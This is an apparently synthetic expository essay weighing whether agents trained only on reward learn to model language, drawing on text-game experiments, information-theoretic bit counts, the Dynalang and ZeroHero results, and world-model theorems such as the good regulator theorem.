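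A fixed sequence of random events might have made memorising unusually easy, so Yao and colleagues also ran each game once with events that varied between attempts. Scores fell on three of the games, but the agent with text and the agent with codes still scored about the same, around 17 percent of the available points. Even with varied events, the agent had seen nearly every description before.

They next tested whether anything the agents had learned about language would help in a new game. They froze the part of each network that had processed text in Zork I and trained the rest for 10,000 steps on Zork III, the most similar game in the collection. The agent with codes, which had learned nothing about text that it could carry over, scored about 0.3 out of 7. The agent trained on real text scored lower, because what it had learned from reward in Zork I was so specific to that game that it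 was less useful than random codes.

Only the version with extra training carried over anything it had learned to Zork III. It scored about 1 point, compared with 0.4 for the best agent that trained on Zork III from the start for ten times as long. In the extra training, the agent read the descriptions before and after a command and predicted the command one token at a time. This is a small text-prediction task, so the agent was not goal-trained in the sense the claim requires. One pair of games is thin evidence, but the result goes against the claim, because the agent gained reusable knowledge of language here only when a text-prediction objective was added to the reward.

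Besides this extra training, Yao and colleagues suggested making agents write their own commands instead of giving them a list of valid ones. They also suggested using methods other than reinforcement learning, and training agents on many games, then testing them on games they have never played, where a memorised table is useless.

Later work addresses parts of this. *STARLING* (2024) trains an agent by reinforcement learning on 100 games generated with the help of large language models and tests it on other sets of games, but still gives it the list of valid actions. *TALES* (2025) collects text adventures in which the player writes short commands and typically gets an error message when the game can't interpret one. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) asks agents questions about the game world, such as where an object is, which could expose an agent that had only memorised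 a winning sequence. But its agents are pretrained language models, so it doesn't test the claim.

### Facts that change in every game

An earlier experiment made memorisation useless by changing the facts every time. Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019), in *RTFM*, built a game called Read to Fight Monsters, in which the agent moves around a small grid with two monsters and two items. The agent receives a goal, such as defeating the Order of the Forest, and a document that explains how this particular world works. To win, it has to combine several facts.

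1. The document lists goblins among the Order of the Forest.
2. The goblin on the grid is a fire goblin, and the other monster belongs to a different team.
3. According to the document, "fanatical" items defeat fire monsters.
4. The sword on the grid is a fanatical sword, so the agent has to pick it up before it attacks the goblin.

The next game may put goblins on another team and make fanatical items work against poison. There are more than 2 million possible worlds, and no assignment of monsters, teams, items and elements appears in both training and testing. The agent gets 1 point for a win, -1 for a loss, and a small penalty for each step. It starts from random parameters and is never shown correct actions to copy.

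In the simplest version of the game, Zhong and colleagues' network won 84 percent of games in training and 83 percent in worlds with new facts. This is much better evidence of reading than a high score in Zork, because the agent can't have memorised facts it had never seen. So the weak version of the claim holds for documents of this kind.

Agents with less suitable network designs stalled at a win rate of about 50 percent. They attacked the right monster, which takes some reading, but picked up an item at random, which is right half the time. This is a problem for the second premise, because an agent can settle on a partial solution that earns a fair amount of reward and never discover the rest. A win or a loss also gives the agent little information about which step it got wrong.

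The full game adds moving monsters, several monsters per team and more varied wording. An agent trained on all of this from the start won only 23 percent of its games, so Zhong and colleagues ordered the training, starting with the simplest version and adding one difficulty at a time. The first stage lasted 100 million steps and each later one 50 million. Training in stages raised the win rate to 65 percent in training and 55 percent in new worlds. On a larger grid, the rates were 61 and 43 percent. The five training runs varied widely, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain. People who played the game could solve it consistently.

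It is also unclear from the game how much language the agent learned. People wrote the templates for the sentences, and the grid shows each object as a word, so "goblin" looks the same in the document as on the map. An agent could do well by finding the statement that mentions "fire" and noting which item words appear in it. That takes skilful searching, but it doesn't require much knowledge of how sentences work, and even less of which word is likely to come next. In later work, *Reading to Learn* (Zhong, 2023) added a first phase in which the model learns how its environment behaves before it learns a policy. That may be a better way to train such agents, but it is further from learning from reward alone.

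### A sign that the agent could ignore

Read to Fight Monsters requires the agent to read, because only the text contains the facts it needs. Reading is optional in the office experiment by Liu and colleagues, on which the parcel example is based.

The agent has to enter the blue office in a building with 12 offices, and the colours change places from one building to the next. It first explores the building in an unscored attempt. Then it starts again, earning 1 point for entering the blue office and losing 0.1 points for every step on the way. During the first attempt, it can walk to a sign that describes where the blue office is. It sees the sign as coloured pixels and begins without knowing any letters or words.

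The sign may describe the office directly, as in "the second office in the third row", or by its position relative to another office, as in "left of" or "above", and one description can chain several of these relations. The text is therefore varied enough to satisfy the third premise, though the grammar fits into a few lines and the vocabulary has only 64 entries.

The agent learned to walk to the sign during the free attempt and then go straight to the blue office. When it lost points, it had read the sign correctly but made small mistakes on the way, such as trying to open a door before reaching one.

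Liu and colleagues then checked whether the agent could understand signs it hadn't seen. They removed every sign containing "3rd office in the 2nd row" from training, including signs that used this phrase as a landmark. The agent understood these signs about as well as the familiar ones. It also succeeded nearly every time in a building where the offices were twice as far apart and where it had trained only with drawn maps, not written signs. So it hadn't simply linked each sign to a fixed sequence of movements.

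The result was weaker on longer descriptions. The agent trained on signs with zero, one or three relations, then faced signs with two. It entered the right office only about 37 percent of the time. Guessing among the 12 offices would be right about 8 percent of the time, and the agent went to the right office or a neighbouring one in 80 percent of cases, so it was clearly using the sign. But if it had learned a general rule for applying one relation after another, two relations should have been no harder than three. It had probably learned to resolve only part of the description.

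### What the probe recovered

Liu and colleagues tested whether the agent took in individual words by freezing the part of the network that processed the sign and training a probe to write out the sign's text from that part's activity. On signs the probe hadn't trained on, its perplexity was 1.1, compared with 4.65 for the same kind of probe on an untrained network of the same design.

The units are uncertain because Liu and colleagues describe perplexity as the negative log likelihood of the correct tokens, which is the logarithm of perplexity as usually defined. If the figures were natural logarithms, 4.65 would be worse than the 4.16 from guessing evenly among the 64 tokens. They are therefore more likely to be ordinary perplexities, which would make the probe's 1.1 close to perfect.

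This is good evidence that the network kept the wording of the sign and not only the location of the office. "The top left corner" and "the first office in the first row" can describe the same place, so if the network had kept only the location, the probe could not have recovered which phrase was on the sign. The comparison with an untrained network reduces the worry that the probe's success may come entirely from its own training. It doesn't remove that worry, because the probe was a small recurrent network, which processes a sentence in order and can learn which words usually follow which.

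The whole sign was visible and the probe only transcribed it, so the result doesn't show that the agent could predict text. Supporting the middle version would require a test with part of the sign hidden, and Liu and colleagues report none. Their study therefore supports the weak version for simple signs but provides very little evidence about the other two.

### When the agent stopped reading

In further experiments, Liu and colleagues varied the training to find out when agents learn to read. These experiments used drawn maps of the building instead of written signs, so they are about looking up information in general rather than language specifically.

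When trained on 10 or more buildings, the agent used the map, but with only 5 it ignored the map and looked into a few offices to work out which building it was in. Each office has one of six colours, so a single look can rule out several of the five buildings. Once the agent knows which building it is in, it can remember where the blue office is. Like the lamp in the parcel example, looking into offices was less informative than the map but good enough. This strategy failed in buildings the agent didn't know.

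When Liu and colleagues reduced the number of map styles from 90 to 30, the agent kept using the map but became worse at interpreting new styles. This fits the first premise well. Whether the agent looked at the map depended on how many buildings it had to tell apart, while seeing more styles helped it understand new ones.

The calculation for the parcel doesn't apply exactly here, because exploring carried no penalty. An agent that checked every office during its exploratory attempt would have done just as well in the attempt that counted. However, training used a discount factor of 0.99, which slightly favours information that arrives early. Learning to use the map may also have been easier than learning to check all 12 offices.

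The training method mattered even more, and it limits what the study can show about reward. The successful method, DREAM, trains one policy to explore and another to reach the office. During training, every building has an identity number. The second policy learns to reach the blue office using a compressed code for that number, and the exploring policy gets credit for observations that reveal the code. This avoids the circular problem that can stop an agent from learning to read. But the exploring policy gets much more direct feedback than the reward for reaching an office, because the code already contains what the agent needs to know about the building. The second policy also had help from demonstrations of the shortest route in its training data.

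None of this training involved predicting text, so it is fair to say that the agent learned to read without being taught language. The claim that it learned from reward alone is harder to support. Liu and colleagues tried three other methods on the drawn maps, including RL², which trains a single policy to maximise reward. None of the agents trained with these methods learned to use the map. They looked into only some of the offices and often entered the wrong one in the attempt that counted. Read to Fight Monsters is therefore the stricter test of learning to read from reward, and its agent needed a carefully arranged series of lessons to master sentences generated from templates.

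## Whether reward alone can teach a whole language

A natural language has tens of thousands of words and far more ways to combine them than the templates in Read to Fight Monsters allow, so premise 2 holds only if training can teach much more than it did there. One way to check whether it can is to calculate how much information a reward can carry.

### Bits per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. Suppose that an agent learns only whether it passed or failed, and that it passes with probability $p$. The result then carries an average of

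$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The most it can carry is 1 bit, when the agent passes half the time. An agent that passes 1 percent of the time gets only about 0.08 bits per episode, because it nearly always fails and another failure tells it very little. An agent that never passes gets nothing.

A million episodes can therefore deliver at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, roughly the size of a text file with 20,000 English words. At a pass rate of 1 percent, they deliver about 10 kilobytes.

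*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an average English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, most of them about the meanings of words and very few about grammar. If this estimate is right, an agent starting from nothing would need at least 12.5 million pass-or-fail episodes to learn as much, because each result gives at most one bit. Even this minimum assumes that the agent passed half of the episodes and used all the information they gave.

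That is a lot, but it isn't out of reach. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines calculated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems, went through 5.3 million episodes. Those episodes could deliver at most 5.3 million bits, a little under half of the estimate for an adult's English. (DeepSeek-R1-Zero already knew English from pretraining, so it could spend those bits on something else.)

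### A document of 1,000 tokens

Next-token prediction gives a learner feedback at every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates how much information that feedback contains. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once a model knows how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11. For most of training it is about 3, because the model can already guess much of what comes next.

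Suppose one system learns to predict a 1,000-token document, while an agent reads the same document, attempts a task that depends on it and finds out whether it passed.

| Learner | Most it can learn from the document |
|---|---|
| Predictor at the start of training | 16,000 bits |
| Predictor during most of training | about 3,000 bits |
| Agent that passes half the time | 1 bit |
| Agent that passes 1 time in 100 | 0.08 bits |

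If each token provides 3 bits of information, a million episodes at the ideal pass rate provide about as much as predicting 333 documents of this length.

The gap is wider for today's reasoning models, which write a lot of text before they get a result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay assumes that a typical episode runs to 10,000 tokens for these models, and a million for longer tasks. It concludes that reinforcement learning offers between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than next-token prediction does. The essay also warns that these figures are based on upper limits, and a method with a higher limit won't necessarily teach a model more.

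### What the count leaves out

Many rewards carry more information than pass or fail. If a robot looks for its parcel behind 12 doors in a fixed order, its score shows how many doors it opened. The 12 possible numbers are equally likely, so the score carries $\log_2 12$, or about 3.6, bits. But once the robot reads the notice reliably and earns 98 points every time, the score carries no information. In theory, a reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits, but according to the Oxford Martin essay, a model is unlikely to be able to extract more than a few useful ones.

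Agents can also use their rewards more efficiently by learning a value estimate, a prediction of future reward from the current situation. If the estimate rises sharply when the robot turns into a corridor, the robot can learn from that turn before the episode ends. The estimate is based on earlier rewards, so it mainly helps the agent learn more from rewards it has already received.

Designers can reduce how much the agent has to learn by building structure into its network, as Zhong and colleagues did for Read to Fight Monsters. But if designers build in most of what the agent needs to know about language, the agent hasn't learned it from the reward.

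The agent also sees the text itself, which contains far more information than the reward. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains why the agent may not learn much from the text. The paper analyses policy-gradient methods, which make an agent's actions more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. If the agent makes $k$ attempts at a problem and gets a pass or fail for each, the useful information is at most $k$ bits. The rest of what happened in those attempts is noise, which tends to cancel out over many repetitions. In principle, the agent's parameters could still pick up more than this about the text, because each update depends on what the agent had just read, but the reward does not favour keeping it.

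The most serious objection to counting bits is that some bits matter more than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which seems impossible if the model gets so little information. It suggests that the few bits in a reward are all about the task, while most of the bits in a text are about details that don't affect it.

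Morris and colleagues provide evidence for this. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, but trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model then solved 91 percent of the problems. When they instead trained the same 13 numbers to reproduce worked solutions, it solved 83 percent. They report its score before training as both 76 and 88 percent, so it is unclear how much it improved. Still, training about 200 bits was enough to bring it close to its best performance.

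This result depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* acknowledges this and concludes that reinforcement learning can't teach language from scratch because that would take far too many bits. The conclusion is based on an argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the numbers above.

The objection also counts against the claim that goal-trained agents would learn to model language. A task-focused reward might teach an agent enough to satisfy the weak version of that claim without teaching it details of the text that a next-token predictor has to know.

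### The exploration deadlock

So far, the count has assumed that the agent reads the text, but it may never start. Like the robot with its notice, the agent gains nothing by seeking out text until it can use it, which it can't learn to do without reading. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020), which introduced the DREAM method that Liu and colleagues later used, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and identifies it as a reason that agents settle on poor strategies.

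The parcel example shows how strong the trap can be. Let $q$ be the share of notices that the robot understands. As before, it earns 98 points when it understands the notice, an average of 92.5 when it makes the detour for nothing, and 93.5 when it skips the notice. The detour therefore pays only when

$$98q + 92.5(1-q) > 93.5, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \tfrac{2}{11}.$$

Until the robot understands about 18 percent of notices, every visit to the notice lowers its average score, so training makes it visit less often. Suppose it needs 10,000 readings to reach 18 percent and happens to visit the notice once in every 100 deliveries. Reaching 18 percent would then take a million deliveries. But if training cuts its visits to one in 10,000 before it gets there, the same number of readings would take 100 million deliveries.

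The trap mostly affects the start of learning. A robot that understands a fifth of the notices will go to look at them anyway, and will see new words when it does. Designers can also avoid the trap by keeping the text in view, as text games do, or by starting with easy lessons, as Zhong and colleagues did. An agent that gets past this stage still has to learn the rest of the language from the little information in its rewards.

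### What happens when prediction is added

Even when an agent can see the text and the reward is informative, it may not learn. Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, put an agent in a simulated room with two objects. An instruction identified one of them by its shape, colour, size, shade or pattern, and the agent got a reward for choosing that one. The agent saw the room as pixels and started without knowing any of the 59 words in the instructions. It showed no sign of learning after millions of episodes of training on reward alone.

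They then gave the agent auxiliary objectives, which are extra training tasks that share its network. It had to predict what it would see next, which words of the instruction fitted what it was looking at, and whether a reward was coming. With these tasks it learned the words, and it learned fastest when they combined the objectives.

Lack of information can't explain why the agent failed without them. With only two objects to choose from, an agent picking at random would be right about half the time, which is when a pass-or-fail reward is most informative. Matching 59 words to their meanings shouldn't take anything like a million bits, so the agent learned far less than its rewards could have taught it. However, the agent also had to learn to see, and predicting images helps with that, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting words was crucial.

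In *Improving Policy Learning via Language Dynamics Distillation*, Zhong, Mu and colleagues (2022) first trained a model to predict what would happen next in demonstrations that came with written descriptions of the environment. The demonstrations didn't include the demonstrator's actions. The model then learned from reward, while a second objective preserved its ability to predict. Across five environments, including Read to Fight Monsters, it did better than agents that learned from reward alone. Part of its advantage may come from the demonstrations themselves, but it also beat other methods that used demonstrations.

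In the most thorough comparison, *Learning to Model the World With Language* (2024), Lin, Du and colleagues argued that going directly from text to actions is hard because the right action also depends heavily on context. When someone says "I put the bowls away", a robot cleaning up should move on to the next job, but a robot serving dinner should fetch the bowls. In both cases, the sentence helps the robot predict that the bowls are in the cupboard. Their agent, Dynalang, therefore learns from language by using it to predict the future.

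1. At each step, Dynalang receives one image and one token and compresses them into an internal code.
2. It learns to reconstruct the image, the token and the reward from its internal state, and to predict the next code.
3. It uses these predictions to imagine how events might unfold, and it learns a policy from the imagined rewards.

Lin and colleagues compared Dynalang with two agents, IMPALA and R2D2, that learned a policy directly from reward. They used HomeGrid, a simulated home with 38 tasks such as finding objects and opening bins. The agents received written instructions, along with hints about where things were and how each bin opened, and corrections when they were heading the wrong way. IMPALA hardly learned the tasks. R2D2 learned to use the instructions and the corrections, which were closely tied to reward, but its score fell when it received a wider variety of hints. Dynalang's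 score rose with every kind of hint.

This counts against premise 2. The hints were true and useful, so premise 1 held, but R2D2, trained on reward, did worse when it had more of them. However, there were only two runs of each agent, and Dynalang differs from R2D2 in many ways besides predicting text. A fairer comparison used the easiest stage of Messenger, a game with a written manual. Lin and colleagues built a version of Dynalang that still predicted images but sent the text straight to the policy. The full Dynalang did much better, even though it started without any knowledge of the tokens. This suggests that predicting text as well as images helped.

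Learning to produce language from reward was difficult for the same reason. In another environment, the agent had to look around a room and answer questions such as "what color is the ball?" by choosing one token at a time. It could do this with a vocabulary of 15 tokens, but it stopped learning when Lin and colleagues increased the vocabulary to 10,000 by adding meaningless tokens. With that vocabulary, a random guess at a one-word answer is right once in 10,000 tries, so the reward provides only about 0.0015 bits per guess on average. The agent learned again once they encouraged it to choose tokens to which its predictive model gave high probability.

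Dynalang was also trained on text before it played. In the second stage of Messenger, a version that had to learn every token during the game struggled. It improved a lot after learning to predict a small collection of game manuals. After training on TinyStories, 2 million short stories written by GPT-4, it did better than a version that used word representations from a pretrained language model. The stories had nothing to do with the game, so Dynalang had learned something about English that it could reuse. Similarly, in the Zork experiments by Yao and colleagues, only the agent with a text-prediction task learned anything that helped it in another game.

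Dynalang is not a goal-trained agent, because part of its training is to predict text. It does support the idea that an agent can learn to model language the other way, by predicting everything it observes.

Prediction can help even when a task gives much better feedback than reward. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) studied supervised tasks on long sequences, where every training example comes with the correct answer. They first trained networks to fill in hidden parts of the task's own data, then trained them on the answers. These networks did far better than networks trained on the answers from the start, even though the extra training used no additional data. It also let ordinary transformers catch up with a newer type of network that had ranked well ahead of them in earlier comparisons.

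None of these networks learned from reward, so the result bears on premise 2 only indirectly. But it shows that a network can fail to find useful structure in its data when it is trained only to do the task. If training on correct answers often isn't enough to teach that structure, training on a single score at the end of an episode is unlikely to do better.

### Learning from random parameters today

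Goal training is now widespread, but developers nearly always apply it to pretrained models. A few recent projects appear to combine reward with prediction. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a reasoning problem. A language model writes out reasoning about what might come next, makes a prediction and gets a reward if it is right. This is reinforcement learning, but its goal is to predict text, so it provides little evidence about whether other goals would lead to the same ability. It also relies on a model that can already reason in words.

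A reward of this kind would be a very slow way to start from nothing. An untrained model that picks from 100,000 tokens at random would be right once in 100,000 tries, which gives it about 0.0002 bits per guess. *BOW* (2025) adds that a hit-or-miss reward can't tell a near miss from a wild guess, and it gives partial credit instead. *RLP* (2025) uses the reward

$$r = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

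where $x_t$ is the true next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $c_t$ is the model's reasoning, and $\bar{p}$ is the prediction without any reasoning. The model gets this reward at every position, however wrong its best guess would have been. *RLP* proves that raising the average reward is the same as reducing the error of the prediction made with reasoning, compared with the one made without it. So a reward can provide much more information about text, but here it does so by measuring how well the model predicts text.

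*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) proposes using reward instead of next-token prediction in the first phase of training, which is closer to premise 2. Recent attempts to train language-using agents from random parameters have still included some prediction.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* tried training from scratch before it turned to existing language models. A "speaker" model summarised a passage. A "listener" model, which had already been trained on English and didn't change during the experiment, used the summary to answer a question about the passage. The speaker's reward depended on how closely the answer matched the correct one.

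An initial test showed that this reward favours good English. The listener's answers got steadily worse as the researchers scrambled or deleted more of the words in a passage. But removing all the common function words, such as "the" and "of", made only a small difference, so the speaker could gain little extra reward by learning to use them.

To give the untrained speaker a better chance, the researchers first trained it on next-word prediction, then alternated between prediction and the summary game four times. The reward never rose, and the speaker soon produced nonsense. Training lasted only 240 steps, and the researchers suggested that longer training or a different design might work. The result is still discouraging, because the speaker failed with far more help than premise 2 allows.

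Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroHero*, had much more success with small agents that also began with random parameters. In one of their environments, an agent received an incomplete household request and had to ask for the missing details. The agents first learned to predict the responses of a large language model that could already do the task, and then learned from reward. After the first phase alone, an agent with 10 million parameters completed 5 percent of tasks when trained on the smallest set of examples and 67 percent when trained on the largest. Learning from reward then raised a smaller agent's success rate to 74 percent on new tasks, compared with 68 percent for the language model it had learned from.

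Sorokin and colleagues report no agent trained on reward alone from the start, so they don't show whether the first phase of training was necessary. But reward didn't seem to improve the agents' language. In Crafter, a survival game in which the agent explains each move before making it, further training on reward alone raised the agent's score but made its writing repetitive. In 72 percent of its responses, it repeated a label that should appear only once, which it had never done before that training. The reward depended on the moves, so the explanations could get worse without lowering it.

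### Training without limit

A defender of the claim can reply that all these agents just needed more training. If "hard enough" means training without limit, even very rare successes will eventually happen, and the agent will learn to read wherever reading earns more reward. Some reinforcement learning methods are proven to reach the best policy on small problems with a fixed number of situations, as long as they keep trying every action. Neural networks that learn from varied text have no such guarantee, but it is reasonable to expect that more training would help.

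How long this takes depends on how fast the agent can practise. A real robot that took one minute per delivery would need about 24 years to collect 12.5 million bits if every delivery supplied a full bit. If it passed only 1 percent of the time, it would need almost 300 years. A simulated robot could do this much faster.

But these figures assume that the robot wastes no information, and real learners waste a lot. Sorokin and colleagues note that language models with under 10 million parameters have learned to write coherent short stories from TinyStories, which contains about 500 million tokens. At 3 bits per token, one pass through the collection offers about 1.5 billion bits. An agent that learned no more from each bit of reward than these models learn from each bit of text would need 1.5 billion episodes, even at the ideal pass rate, to learn the simple English of children's stories.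 With a simulator that runs 1,000 episodes per second, this would take 17 days, or about 7 months at a pass rate of 1 percent. These numbers are very rough, but they suggest that the lack of information in rewards makes learning a language slow but not impossible. The agents that had informative rewards and still didn't learn are stronger evidence against premise 2.

The reply also makes the claim less useful. If an agent would learn to model language only after more training than anyone will ever give it, we shouldn't expect the agents people build to model language.

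Unlimited training also creates a problem for premise 3, because it gives a large network time to memorise any text it sees repeatedly. The defender therefore also needs an endless supply of new text, but very little of the world's writing comes with a task an agent can attempt and a way to score the result.

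## What an agent's competence implies about its internal model

Premise 3 is that an agent can't use the information in a text without representing the regularities of language. No theorem appears to prove this, but a few results come close. They show what an agent's world model, its internal model of how the environment responds to actions, must contain given how well the agent performs. They depend only on performance, so they apply however the agent was trained. If they also covered text, they would give premise 3 the support it needs.

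### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as an airport's control tower or the part of a cow's brain that controls its blood temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that the best regulators have to be models of what they regulate. They hoped the result would tell neuroscientists what to look for in the brain.

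The system is in one of several states, the regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Such a regulator minimises the outcome's entropy, the average number of bits of information that the outcome carries.

1. Suppose that in one particular state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, outcomes would be more predictable, so this regulator isn't the best possible.
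2. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state, although several responses may lead to it.
3. Varying those responses at random achieves nothing, so the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response for each state.

In the theorem, "model" means only a function from states to responses, so any regulator with a fixed response for each state counts as one. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators aren't models even in this sense, though those regulators are unnecessarily complex.

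According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the original good regulator paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still debate whether it shows what its title claims. Suppose a robot has to find a parcel but never leaves the entrance. It counts as an ideal regulator because it fails every time, which makes the outcome perfectly predictable. It also counts as a model of the parcel's location because it has a fixed response to every location, which is to stay put. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) likewise object in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator could qualify by doing the same thing in every state.

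*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that capable agents need one. Researchers have also built many artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. But if every successful agent can be interpreted this way, the interpretation can't help us find out which agents contain a language model.

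### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) identifies two problems with the proof. The first is that the regulator could just copy the state of the system. The second is that it observes that state directly, while a real agent has to infer it from evidence. The second problem is fairly easy to fix, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to imperfect knowledge and to outcomes that depend partly on chance. But this shows only that the simplest ideal regulator behaves as if it first estimates the state and then acts on that estimate, and it may work quite differently inside.

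Wentworth gave the regulator a memory so that the theorem would imply something about the regulator's internals. The regulator receives evidence, stores something, and only later learns which task it has to do. The repaired theorem needs four conditions.

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to remember the evidence until it learns the task.
- It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
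- The tasks are varied enough. Whenever two pieces of evidence justify different probabilities about the world, at least one possible task calls for different behaviour.

Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must contain exactly the probabilities that the evidence justifies, in some encoding.

For example, suppose one notice gives a 70 percent chance that the parcel is in room seven, another gives 90 percent, and otherwise the parcel is in room nine. If the task is always to fetch the parcel, the robot should try room seven and then room nine after either notice, so it needn't remember which one it read. Now suppose a later message sometimes offers the robot a choice. It can stay at the entrance for 80 points, or it can go to room seven and get 100 points if the parcel is there and nothing if it isn't. The robot should stay after the first notice and go after the second, so it has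 to remember which notice it read.

This argument supports an internal model of the world, but it counts against a model of language. "The top left room" and "the first room in the first row" describe the same place, so they justify the same probabilities. A robot that stores as little as it can would forget which of the two it read, unless a later task depended on the wording. Trained networks don't have to store so little. Liu and colleagues used a probe on their office agent and recovered the wording of the sign, so the part of the network they probed stored more than the agent needed.

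### An agent with many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, which allows for imperfect decisions and doesn't require the agent to economise on memory. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, or $P$ for short. These probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other.

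A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal must happen now, at the next step or at some later time. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent receives its goal as an input, so researchers can give it a new goal and watch what it does.

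For an agent with failure rate $\delta$, the chance of achieving any goal of depth up to $n$ must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest chance any agent could have. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 60 percent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 57 percent of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that researchers can then work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

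$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Deeper goals and fewer failures both make the estimate more accurate. Greater depth can offset a high failure rate. For example, the guarantee is the same for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth up to 951 as for one with a failure rate of 0.05 on goals of depth up to 101.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and researchers want to know how likely it is to open when the robot pushes it. They give the robot this goal: either turn left now and then have the door open at most $k$ times in 50 pushes, or turn right now and then have it open more than $k$ times.

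The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so only its first turn matters, and that turn works like a bet. If the door opens half the time, the robot should turn right when $k$ is 10 and left when $k$ is 40. As the researchers raise $k$ from 0, the robot switches from right to left at some value $k^*$, close to the number of times the door typically opens. Dividing $k^*$ by 50 gives an estimate of the probability that the door opens.

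An imperfect robot may choose the worse bet when the two are nearly equal. With a failure rate of $\delta$, the bet it chooses must still have a chance of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, which is about 0.487 when $\delta$ is 0.05. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a random quantity is to be far from its average, then limits how far off the switch can be. For $N$ pushes,

$$|k^* - NP| \le \sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}$$

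Dividing by $N$ gives the error in the probability. Each push takes two subgoals, one for returning to the door and pushing it, and one for the result. The first turn adds another, so the depth is $n = 2N+1$. Substituting $N = (n-1)/2$ gives the bound in the theorem.

### A common event and a rare one

Take $n = 101$, which allows 50 pushes, and $\delta = 0.05$. If the door opens half the time, the largest possible error is

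$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100 \times 0.95}} \approx 0.073$$

The estimate is therefore between 0.43 and 0.57. In this case the range is wider than it needs to be. Even when $k$ is 24 or 25, the better bet has a 56 percent chance and the worse one 44 percent, so the robot has to choose correctly both times. It switches at exactly 25, which gives an estimate of 0.5.

If the door opens 1 percent of the time, the bound is

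$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{100 \times 0.95}} \approx 0.014$$

This error is smaller, but it is larger than the probability itself. The door stays shut for all 50 pushes with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 percent, so the robot should bet that the door never opens. A robot that believed the door was permanently locked would make the same bet. With this failure rate, the robot can bet this way whenever the true probability that a push opens the door is below about 1.4 percent, and the estimate is then 0.

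Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent may not need to learn about some rare events if its skill is limited or it can handle only goals with a limited number of subgoals. For an event with a 1 percent chance, the bound requires goals with almost 21,000 subgoals to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Goals that end at the next step

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals about the next step without having learned these probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. If pushing opens a door 90 percent of the time and pulling opens it 20 percent of the time, the robot should push, and the same is true if the figures are 9 and 2 percent. Their proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then as good as any other, so the agent's choices are compatible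 with every probability from 0 to 1.

This excludes many simple reading tasks. A robot that only has to read a notice and immediately choose one door can perform perfectly without the kind of world model the theorem describes.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. The agents had explored by acting at random for 500 to 10,000 steps. The table gives the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over ten agents for each amount of experience.

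| Maximum goal depth in the test | 500 steps of experience | 10,000 steps of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 100 hardly helped, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own mistaken beliefs. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on failure, but low average failure was enough for the method to work in this small environment.

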